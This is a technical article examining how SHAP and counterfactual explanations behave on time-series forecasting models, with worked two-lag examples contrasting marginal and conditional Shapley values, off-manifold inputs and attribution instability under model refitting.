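# Limits of SHAP and Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Forecasting Models

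## How SHAP and counterfactuals explain a forecast

SHAP and counterfactual explanations are two widely used methods for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered input for which the same model gives a different prediction. Neither method requires anyone to read the model's internal parameters, which makes both attractive for large neural networks, whose millions of parameters are hard to interpret. Analysts now apply them to models that forecast time series such as sales, power demand or share prices. Time series pose problems for both methods, mostly because the inputs are successive values of the same quantity and so carry much the same information.

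### What goes into a forecaster and what comes out

A forecaster is a model that maps a window of past values to predicted future values. Each past value is a lag, with lag 1 the most recent and lag 2 the one before it. The horizon is the set of future time steps the model predicts. Many forecasters also take covariates, which are other series such as price or temperature. Some also take quantities that an analyst computes from the lags, such as a five-day moving average.

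Forecasting windows vary widely in their number of time steps. In *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025) set four tasks. The smallest uses 8 months of car-part sales to predict the next 2. The others use 20 business days of share prices to predict the next 5, 72 hours of pedestrian counts to predict the next 18, and 1,440 minutes of electricity use to predict the next 360.

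Some current forecasters are time series foundation models, which developers train on many series so that users can apply them to new ones without retraining. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) examine two of them, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, and write each as a function from T past numbers to H future ones, a description that also fits a two-day moving average.

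An 18-hour forecast has 18 values, but the Shapley formula divides only one number among the inputs. The analyst therefore has to choose which number to explain, such as the forecast for a particular hour, the last value of the horizon, or an average. A recent variant, *TempShap* (2026), gives results by input lag and by horizon step. It divides the forecast's error rather than the forecast itself, so it can run only after the true values are known.

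### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a joint payoff should share it, given what every smaller group could have earned on its own. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on his answer. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction.

A coalition is a set S of inputs whose values count as known, while all other inputs count as missing. The value function v(S) is the rule that says what the model predicts when only the inputs in S are known. With every input known, v is the actual prediction f(x). With none known, v is the baseline, usually the model's average prediction over the data. For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

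φᵢ = Σ w(S) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with w(S) = s! (d − s − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks input i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The difference in the brackets is what input i adds when it joins S. If the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order, w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S come before input i, and φᵢ is the average change in v when input i is revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the counting argument for this interpretation of the weights in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

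With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({2}) )

φ₂ = ½ ( v({2}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1,2}) − v({1}) )

Adding the two lines cancels v({1}) and v({2}) and leaves v({1,2}) − v(∅). For any number of inputs, the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Every order of revealing the inputs starts at the baseline and ends at the prediction, so the changes along the way sum to that difference, and so do their averages across all orders.

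Subtracting the lines instead gives φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}). The total therefore depends only on the values of v when all inputs are known and when none are, while the split depends on the values v assigns when only some are known. An analyst can check the total against the forecast but has no comparable check on the split.

The cases in between need a convention, because most models cannot run with an input missing. SHAP replaces the missing inputs with values from the data and averages the resulting predictions. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known inputs, and offer an optional shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. Later work distinguishes a marginal value function, which draws the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, from a conditional one, which draws them from their distribution given the known ones. The two generally give different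 Shapley values when the inputs are correlated.

Shapley also proved a uniqueness theorem, which SHAP users often cite as the main justification for the method. His formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares add too. Lundberg and Lee prove a version for model explanations. Both results take v as given, so they do not help an analyst choose between the marginal and conditional versions of v.

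Exact SHAP values also take too much computation for most forecasters. A model with d inputs has 2 to the power d coalitions, which is about a million for the 20-day price window and roughly 5 × 10²¹ for the 72-hour pedestrian window. Software therefore approximates the values. One method samples random orders of the inputs, and another, Kernel SHAP, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Decision trees are an exception because TreeSHAP uses their structure to compute exact values quickly. For Chronos, an earlier relative of Chronos-2, Widener and colleagues trained a tree model to imitate the forecaster and explained the tree model instead, which adds another gap between the explanation and the forecaster.

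### How a counterfactual is found

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. In their opening example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation has the general form that the model returned p because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many different changes to the inputs would usually produce p′, and the ideal one changes them as little as possible.

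That makes the search an optimisation problem. Given a model f, an input x and a target output y′, find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d is a measure of distance. In practice Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms, λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises a miss of the target and the second penalises distance from the original. They solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

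To measure the distance, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around their median, and adding up the results. A change of one unit then adds little to the distance if the input varies a lot. Minimizing this sum also tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to put into words.

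The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for the changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had a college grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48. Under plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Under the weighted absolute distance, with the same model, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score dropped to 32.4.

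A counterfactual explanation of a forecast needs a target for a whole stretch of future values. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) define this target as a band, with lower and upper bounds at each future step, and search for an altered history whose forecast stays inside it. In their example, a shop has 14 days of past sales and wants its 12-day forecast to rise. Their algorithm, ForecastCF, adjusts the 14 past values by gradient descent until all 12 predictions lie within a rising band.

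ForecastCF departs from the general definition by minimising only how far the forecast lies from the bounds, with no penalty for changing the history. The search begins at the real history and stops once the forecast fits, so the result will often be close to the original, but it is not guaranteed to be the closest. A search that treats every time step as a separate feature can also break the dependence between steps and produce an implausible series (*Navigating Time's Possibilities*, 2026).

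### Local and global explanations, and two causal terms

Shapley values and counterfactuals are local explanations, meaning that they explain one prediction from one window. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. Analysts often produce one from SHAP by averaging each input's absolute Shapley values across a dataset. A partial dependence plot is also global. It shows the average prediction as one input is set to each of a range of values while the other inputs in each record stay the same. Local and global explanations can differ sharply. For example, a holiday indicator may contribute little on average over a year but account for most of the forecast for 25 December.

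In the theory of causation, a confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome, and so makes them move together. Suppose a toy shop cuts its prices every December, when Christmas raises sales anyway. The season is a confounder of price and sales, so the shop's records will show low prices alongside high sales even if the price cuts don't affect sales.

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. If the owner halves the price on a randomly chosen day in June, that is do(price = half), and the resulting sales may be very different from sales on the December days when the price was equally low. A forecasting model trained on the records can still predict sales well from price, because price indicates the season, even if the model gets the effect of a price cut wrong.

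### Two forecasters that nearly agree

A small invented example illustrates the difficulties with numbers simple enough to work through by hand. A forecasting model has two inputs, the latest value of a series, x1, and the value before it, x2. Both are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.9, which is the series' one-step autocorrelation, or its correlation with its own previous value. Today x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.5.

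Forecaster A predicts x1, the latest value. Forecaster B predicts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, the average of the last two values. Today A predicts 2 and B predicts 1.75.

The gap between the two forecasts is always 0.5·(x1 − x2). The variance of x1 − x2 is 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.9 = 0.2, so the gap has a variance of 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. Today's gap of 0.25 is therefore ordinary. The forecasts have a correlation of about 0.97 across the whole series, and someone who saw only the forecasts would need a fair amount of data to tell which model was running.

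A ignores x2, while B weights it as heavily as x1. Their predictions differ clearly at an input such as (2, −2), where A predicts 2 and B predicts 0. But a series with an autocorrelation of 0.9 almost never jumps from −2 to 2 in one step, so this is an off-manifold input, a combination of values that the data hardly ever contain.

It is not obvious whether A and B should get different explanations. One view is that they should, because their formulas differ. Another is that x2 deserves some credit for A's forecast, because x2 tells us a great deal about x1, so knowing x2 alone already narrows down what A will predict. Both forecasters predict 0 on average. With that average as the baseline, SHAP divides 2 among the inputs for A and 1.75 for B. The two views disagree about how much each input should get.

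### Where the four criticisms come from

Widener and colleagues make all four criticisms in the context of forecasting models, in the literature review of their August 2025 paper. They use the criticisms to motivate their own proposal, a causal rating of forecasters, but do not test them in their experiments, so support for each has to come from other sources.

They cite Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023), *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, for the first two complaints, that SHAP is sensitive to correlation among features and that a counterfactual explains only one outcome instead of the entire model. Alfeo and colleagues classify mental states from functional MRI recordings of brain activity, and they use the two complaints to introduce BoCSoR, their own measure of feature importance, which combines many counterfactuals.

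The correlation complaint also applies to forecasting, if anything more strongly, because neighbouring lags of an autocorrelated series are correlated by definition. The complaint about single outcomes means something different here. A brain recording falls into one of a few classes, and the counterfactual shows what would move it into another. A forecasting model returns a number for every step of its horizon, so there is no natural "other class", and anyone who wants a counterfactual must first define the target.

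The third and fourth criticisms come from one sentence, in which Widener and colleagues write that attribution methods such as SHAP, along with partial dependence plots, are "often limited in capturing causality or robustness under input perturbation". They cite *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method* (Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with their own paper. The sentence does not mention counterfactual explanations. A few lines later, Widener and colleagues describe counterfactual reasoning approvingly, as a way for people to interrogate a model.

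Extending the remark to counterfactuals therefore takes an argument, and much of the argument about causality is already in the founding paper by Wachter and colleagues. They acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and in effect treats the variables as independent. They defend this choice because accurate causal models are hard to build and a person checking a decision for wrong data does not need one. This defence is reasonable for checking data but weaker for someone who wants to act on the explanation, because changing one feature can have downstream effects on others, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes.

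A counterfactual is a perturbed input. Wachter and colleagues observe that it is essentially the same thing as an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. A counterfactual therefore shows one change to the input that is enough to produce a given result. It does not show how the model responds to disturbances in real data, such as a faulty sensor or a missing day. Günther and colleagues also cite findings that a small change in the input can lead to a different counterfactual. Those findings concern explanation stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input is disturbed or the model is refitted. This differs from model robustness, which is how little the forecasts or their accuracy change under disturbance.

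Jander and colleagues raise a related objection, which is that explanation and robustness methods alter observed values. A user of a forecaster may care more about what happens when the process behind the series changes, for example when its trend steepens or its autocorrelation rises, and editing single values represents such changes poorly.

Four questions follow from the criticisms:

1. How far do the Shapley values of a forecast depend on correlation among its inputs, and on the analyst's way of filling in the missing ones?
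2. How much does one counterfactual reveal about a forecaster, and can many of them together describe the whole model?
3. Does either method measure what would happen in the world if someone intervened on an input?
4. Does either method show how a forecaster behaves when its inputs are noisy, incomplete or otherwise disturbed?

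## Why correlated inputs change Shapley values

To find v({1}) for a forecaster with two lags, SHAP fills the slot for lag 2 with many values and averages the forecasts. If the lags were independent, it would make no difference whether the analyst drew those values conditional on lag 1. At a correlation of 0.9 it makes a large difference, because a high value usually follows another high value. This decision is a choice of value function, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

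### Two ways to fill in a missing lag

The marginal value function ignores the link between known and missing inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here x_S stands for today's values of the known inputs, X_R for randomly drawn values of the rest, and E for the average. To compute v({1}) when x1 = 2, the software sets lag 1 to 2 in every past record, leaves lag 2 unchanged, and averages the forecasts. When several inputs are missing, their values come from the same record, which preserves the correlations among them but not their correlations with the known inputs.

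The conditional value function keeps that link:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average forecast over the cases in which the known inputs actually had today's values. For v({1}), it covers only the days when lag 1 was 2, and lag 2 averaged 1.8 on those days.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Here, "interventional" means changing the numbers that go into the model, not changing anything in the shop or the power grid.

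Lundberg and Lee's definition is the conditional version, but their shortcut computes the marginal one, as the software paper *shapr* (2025) points out. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) reports that the popular shap package gives mainly marginal values, while shapr gives conditional ones. TreeSHAP has a marginal mode and a "path-dependent" mode, which approximates the conditional average from how the training records split at each branch. Gnasso (2026) notes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases default to the marginal mode. An analyst who accepts the defaults will therefore usually get marginal values, perhaps without knowing there was a choice.

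### The formulas for a linear forecaster

Suppose f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where each input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. In both versions, the baseline v(∅) is 0 and v({1,2}) is the forecast, so they differ only in v({1}) and v({2}).

In the marginal version the missing input averages 0, so v({1}) = β1·x1 and v({2}) = β2·x2. Putting these into the two-input Shapley formula gives

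φ1 = ½·β1·x1 + ½·(β1·x1 + β2·x2 − β2·x2) = β1·x1

and likewise φ2 = β2·x2. The correlation has dropped out. With any number of inputs, the marginal value of input i in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, set out.

In the conditional version a known x1 changes what to expect of x2. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the expected value of x2 is ρ·x1, and the expected value of x1 given x2 is ρ·x2. Therefore

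v({1}) = β1·x1 + β2·ρ·x1 and v({2}) = β2·x2 + β1·ρ·x2

and the Shapley formula now gives

φ1 = β1·x1 + ½ρ·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

φ2 = β2·x2 + ½ρ·(β1·x2 − β2·x1)

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same two formulas. The extra term moves credit from one input to the other. Lag 1 gains half of lag 2's contribution as predicted from lag 1, and loses half of its own contribution as predicted from lag 2. The total stays the same because the term has opposite signs in the two formulas, and the term is zero when ρ = 0. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the two versions also coincide for linear models with more inputs when those inputs are independent.

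### What forecasters A and B get

Forecaster A, which predicts x1, has the coefficients 1 and 0. Forecaster B, the two-lag average, has 0.5 and 0.5. With x1 = 2, x2 = 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, the formulas give:

| | Forecast | Marginal, lag 1 | Marginal, lag 2 | Conditional, lag 1 | Conditional, lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.325 | 0.675 |
| Forecaster B | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1125 | 0.6375 |

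The marginal Shapley values differ sharply between two models that make almost the same predictions. Lag 2 gets 0% of the total in model A and 43% in model B, although today's forecasts differ by only 0.25. A team that refits its model every month could get a model like A in March and one like B in April, with hardly any change in accuracy, and would then have to explain why lag 2 had suddenly begun to matter.

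The mismatch gets worse as the correlation rises. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.22 across the whole series, and the difference between their marginal values for lag 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5. At an autocorrelation of 0.99, the standard deviation would fall to 0.07 for the forecasts but stay at 0.5 for the marginal values. For conditional values, it would shrink along with that of the forecasts, from 0.12 to 0.04.

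In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) measure the distance between two models by how far their predictions differ on the data. They prove that conditional explanations are stable by this measure, while marginal ones can be unstable or even ill-defined, because two models that agree on every record may still have different marginal values. They connect this to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

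Conditional values have that stability, but they can credit a lag that the forecaster never reads. A doesn't use lag 2, yet lag 2 gets 0.675 of A's forecast, slightly more than it gets from B, where it carries half the weight. The conditional columns therefore don't show which forecaster uses lag 2. As the correlation approaches 1, conditional values approach an equal split whatever the formula, so twenty nearly identical lags would each get about a twentieth.

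A's conditional values satisfy one of Shapley's four conditions, that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, although they may seem to breach it. The condition applies to v, and in the conditional version lag 2 changes v because, on its own, it raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.9 · 1.5 = 1.35. Lag 2 therefore contributes 1.35 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.675.

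### Inputs that the series never produces

Marginal filling has another problem, which doesn't show up in A and B because they are linear. With x1 held at 2, lag 2 should be close to 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44, but marginal filling draws lag 2 from its whole range. About 16% of draws are −1 or lower, even though −1 is 6.4 conditional standard deviations below the expected value. The series would practically never go from −1 to 2 in one step. About 83% of draws lie more than two conditional standard deviations from the expected value.

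Most of v({1}) therefore comes from off-manifold inputs. This is harmless for A and B because they remain linear outside the data. A neural network or a set of decision trees may return almost anything there, because training never penalised its errors on such inputs.

Suppose forecaster C is a copy of A with a crude fault filter. It predicts x1, but returns 0 when the two lags differ by more than 1.5, a gap meant to indicate a broken sensor. On real data the filter acts about once in 1,250 steps, so C and A almost always make the same prediction. Today both predict 2. But when lag 1 is held at 2 and lag 2 is drawn from its marginal distribution, the filter acts on 69% of the draws. As a result, C's marginal Shapley values are 1.11 for lag 1 and 0.89 for lag 2, while A's are 2 and 0. C's conditional values are within 0.002 of A's.

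Lag 2 arguably deserves some credit because C reads it. But the 0.89 comes almost entirely from situations that hardly ever arise, so someone who saw only that number would wrongly conclude that lag 2 plays a large part in everyday forecasts.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define Shapley values with conditional expectations, and that the marginal expectations they used as a shortcut are correct. The paper's example has two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and a model f = x1 that ignores x2. The baseline is ½. In the conditional version, knowing x2 is enough to know the prediction, because x2 always equals x1. The Shapley value of x2 is then x1/2 − 1/4, which is 0.25 when both inputs are 1. In the marginal version, the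 Shapley value of x2 is 0.

Their argument for preferring the 0 is causal, but it concerns only the model. They distinguish the true feature, such as what the shop actually sold the day before yesterday, from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. Even if the true features depend on each other in ways nobody understands, an analyst can put 2 in one slot and −1 in the other whatever the shop sold. These inputs cause the model's output, Y. The effect of setting some of them while leaving the rest at their natural distribution is, in do-notation, E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ], which equals the marginal value function. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how sales on different days influence each other.

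Conditional Shapley values can do practical harm by crediting features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a fairness review in which the model must not use a certain feature. Even if the model does not use it, conditional values may give the feature a large share of the credit and persuade reviewers that the model relies on it. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a sparse linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional method also credited the other seven.

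Rozenfeld has a more fundamental objection to conditional values. With two inputs, they are the average of two sets of causal Shapley values, which follow an assumed causal order. One set assumes that x1 drives x2, and the other assumes that x2 drives x1. For forecaster A these sets are (2, 0) and (0.65, 1.35), which average to the conditional values (1.325, 0.675). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated inputs. The objection is stronger for lags, because one of the two sets assumes that the later value drove the earlier one. It is weaker against an analyst who wants conditional values as a measure of information, because today's sales do reveal something about yesterday's, even though they did not cause them.

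Rozenfeld regards off-manifold inputs as a practical problem caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often fix it at least partly. The example of C suggests otherwise for strongly autocorrelated series, because C extrapolates exactly as its designer intended and its marginal values still describe conditions that will rarely occur.

### The case for conditional values

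Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, follow Lundberg and Lee's definition literally. They argue that the independence assumption in Kernel SHAP is a rough approximation that can give very wrong answers, even for a linear model, and that the conditional distribution should be estimated properly instead. They propose three basic methods. The Gaussian method assumes that the inputs are jointly normal. The copula method keeps each input's own distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between inputs. The empirical method fills in missing values from past records, giving more weight to records whose known inputs resemble today's. They also combine the methods, using the empirical one for coalitions of up to three known inputs and the Gaussian or copula one for larger coalitions.

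They tested these on simulated data, where they could compute the true conditional values. In three dimensions, they used normal inputs with correlations from 0 to 0.98, skewed inputs with heavy tails, and inputs with two separate clusters. They tested each type of input with a linear model and a tree-based model, and explained 1,000 test cases per setting. With normal inputs and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation passed 0.05.

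Their hardest setting had ten skewed, heavy-tailed inputs and a tree model. The average error per Shapley value was:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best method cut the error to about a sixth. TreeSHAP, which its developers had described as partly accounting for dependence, did no better than Kernel SHAP.

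Aas and colleagues also compared the methods on real time series. They computed 28 summary features, such as the mean and maximum of each series, from a year of daily bank balances and transactions, and trained a tree model to predict mortgage default. Kernel SHAP and the combined method gave similar values for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but different values for two that were strongly related to many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. The true conditional values are unknown for these data, so we can't tell which method was closer.

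The simulations can't settle the dispute either. Aas and colleagues count distance from the conditional value as error. Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models and normal inputs in 3 and 10 dimensions, and found that the marginal values were the accurate ones. But they measured error against the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is the marginal value. A's marginal split of (2, 0) and its conditional split differ by 0.675 for each lag, so each is off by that amount when measured against the other. Each experiment shows that an estimator designed for one quantity is inaccurate for the other. The simulations by Aas and colleagues do establish the narrower but useful point that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values poorly.

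### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and they present one experiment in support of each.

The experiment on marginal Shapley values used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub records to predict whether a borrower would default. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. This was close to certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in the output when that feature moves to its average. The experiment still shows what a rejected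 applicant would want to know if the bank's formula alone decides who gets a loan.

In their example supporting conditional values, they used the fitted model only to find which genes mattered. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. A sparse regression (the lasso) tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it can easily keep the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values did.

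In a follow-up to the second experiment, Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs, and explained it with marginal values. This combination did about as well as the lasso with conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants credit spread across lags may therefore do better to choose a model that spreads weight across them than to compute conditional values.

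Chen and colleagues also find a use for the credit that conditional Shapley values give to unused features. They left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional values still gave it some importance because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. A reviewer could use this to detect a model that reconstructs a forbidden feature from permitted ones, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find the stand-ins. Sundararajan and Najmi count the same behaviour as a fault in a fairness review. Which view is right depends on whether the rule forbids using the feature as an input or forbids tracking it through other inputs.

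### What conditional values cost to estimate

Marginal Shapley values can be computed from just past records and the model, but conditional values also require the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, for every coalition.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over past records that match today's known inputs exactly fails when inputs are continuous. If no past record shares any of today's values, the only match is today's own record, so v(S) equals the full forecast as soon as one input is known. The first input in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input an equal share. A would get (1, 1) and B (0.875, 0.875), regardless of their formulas. Accepting near matches avoids this, but in the diabetes data the attributions changed with the tolerance, and there was no clear way to choose it.

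Because many competing versions of v are in use, Sundararajan and Najmi consider Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification for SHAP. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing inputs with values from a single reference input. It assigns zero to any input the model doesn't use and doesn't require a distribution over inputs. Someone using a forecasting model could take the same day last week as the reference to explain why the forecast has changed since then. However, mixing old and new lags can still produce off-manifold inputs, and the explanation depends on the reference.

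More recent work mostly uses regression. The conditional expectation is the prediction from the known inputs with the smallest mean squared error, so a regression that predicts the forecaster's output from those inputs alone estimates v(S). For forecaster A and lag 2, that regression has a slope of 0.9 and gives the correct value of 1.35 at x2 = 1.5. The difficulty is that each coalition needs its own regression, so eight inputs need 254, leaving out the two trivial coalitions, and twenty lags need about a million.

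Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduce the computation each regression needs by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a new table as part of its input and predicts from it without retraining. In their simulation, the correlation between any two of the eight inputs was ρ raised to the power of the distance between them, as it is for eight successive values of a series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, TabPFN beat methods that learn to generate the missing inputs. Methods that assume normally distributed inputs did better still, but that assumption was true here, and they got notably worse when the researchers switched to a skewed distribution. Across all the tests, TabPFN was the most accurate method in most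 cases and only slightly behind in the others, at a fraction of the running time.

That helps with short windows. Olsen and Christensen used only datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition. They also tried a single TabPFN model for all coalitions at once, with context limited to 50,000 rows. That limit allows about 197 rows per coalition with eight inputs, but less than one with twenty lags. Sampling coalitions reduces the work, but each sampled coalition still needs a good conditional estimate, and Miroshnikov and colleagues consider conditional values infeasible when there are many inputs.

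High correlation between inputs can also make confidence intervals for Shapley values unreliable. Gnasso built intervals for a global version of conditional Shapley values, which measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions each input accounts for. With 500 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between two inputs, the 95% intervals for those inputs contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not fix the problem. For correlations of about 0.9 and above, which neighbouring lags often reach, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the correlated group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling.

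Grouping correlated features also reduces the disagreement between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Aas and colleagues add up the Shapley values within clusters of correlated features, and Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional totals are equal if the groups are independent of each other and the model adds up their contributions. A forecaster that uses lags and an unrelated price series could therefore get one total for "recent sales" and another for "price", each the same under both methods. For A and B, grouping the two lags gives totals of 2 and 1.75, which are just the forecasts.

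### Which question each version answers

Gnasso argues that conditional and marginal Shapley values estimate different things and that neither version is better in general. In one of his simulations, the model is f = 2·x1 + x3, and x1 has a correlation of 0.8 with x2, which the model doesn't use. The correct global importance of x2 is 1.28 in the conditional version and exactly 0 in the marginal version.

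Marginal values measure how much each input to the model's formula moves a given output if the other inputs do not move with it. An engineer who wants to drop lag 2 from forecaster A's data feed needs these values. Lag 2's marginal value of 0 is correct for this purpose because the model never reads that lag, while its conditional value of 0.675 could lead the engineer to maintain an unused feed. With a nonlinear model, the engineer should also check how many of the filled-in inputs could really occur, as the forecaster C example shows.

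Conditional values measure how much learning each input shifts the best guess of the model's prediction, given how the inputs normally move together. If the feed for lag 1 fails, for example, someone may want to know how much of A's forecast they can still infer from lag 2. The conditional value function gives 1.35 out of 2, while the marginal one gives 0. Conditional values also suit an analyst who cares about patterns in the series and regards the choice between A and B as an accident of fitting.

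For most people who ask why a forecaster produced a particular number, the marginal version is closer to what they mean, and Chen and colleagues reach the same view about most uses of explainable AI. On autocorrelated inputs, however, the marginal version can change more than the conditional one when the model is refitted. An analyst who can compute both can also learn from the difference between them. For forecaster A, lag 2 has a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.675, so all of its credit comes from its correlation with lag 1.

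## SHAP on lagged inputs: measured instability and attempted repairs

Practical forecasting models use far more than two lags. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, predict a German grid operator's hourly electrical load for the coming week. Their model takes 2,184 input values: 168 hourly values from the past week for each of seven series, and 168 future values for each of six calendar and weather series. In most of these series, adjacent values are nearly the same. Forecasters A and B differed in whether they relied on one lag or shared the weight with its neighbour, and the same choice therefore arises hundreds of times in this model.

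### Why long windows are harder than two lags

Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous value plus noise. The best forecast from lag 1 explains 81% of the variance in the next value, and the best forecast from lag 2 alone explains 66%. If the coefficient is 0.99 instead, the figures are 98% and 96%. A model can then forecast almost equally well from either lag, so the weight it gives each one can depend on accidents of fitting.

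Long windows also make SHAP slow to compute. Permutation SHAP reveals the inputs in random orders. Hertel and colleagues calculate that with ten orders, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 samples to fill in the missing values, one explanation takes 2,184 · 10 · 2 · 100 = 4,368,000 model runs. This took about eight minutes on their load data. Many of those runs use impossible inputs, such as a calendar in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight, or a winter day at 30 °C.

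A forecast also has many outputs. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) proves that any attribution rule that keeps Shapley's four conditions must treat each output separately. A full explanation of the load forecast would therefore contain 2,184 · 168 = 366,912 Shapley values. An analyst can average each input's values over the week, which gives exactly that input's attribution for the week's average forecast because Shapley values add across games. But if an input raises Monday's forecast and lowers Tuesday's by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the average.

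### How much the rankings move

The earlier example of a team whose monthly refit turns A into B was invented, but Pizarroso Gonzalo (2025) measured the effect in *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*, using artificial series with known drivers. The SHAP ranking of individual lags was unstable under small refits in all three models tested: a random forest, which averages many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step; and a version of Informer, a Transformer for long series.

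Combining lags into blocks made the rankings more stable. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, rose by up to 0.23 for the tree models, and the lists of top inputs overlapped more. Some of that gain probably arises because blocks are easier to rank than individual lags, since two drivers often differ clearly in importance while adjacent lags of the same driver hardly differ.

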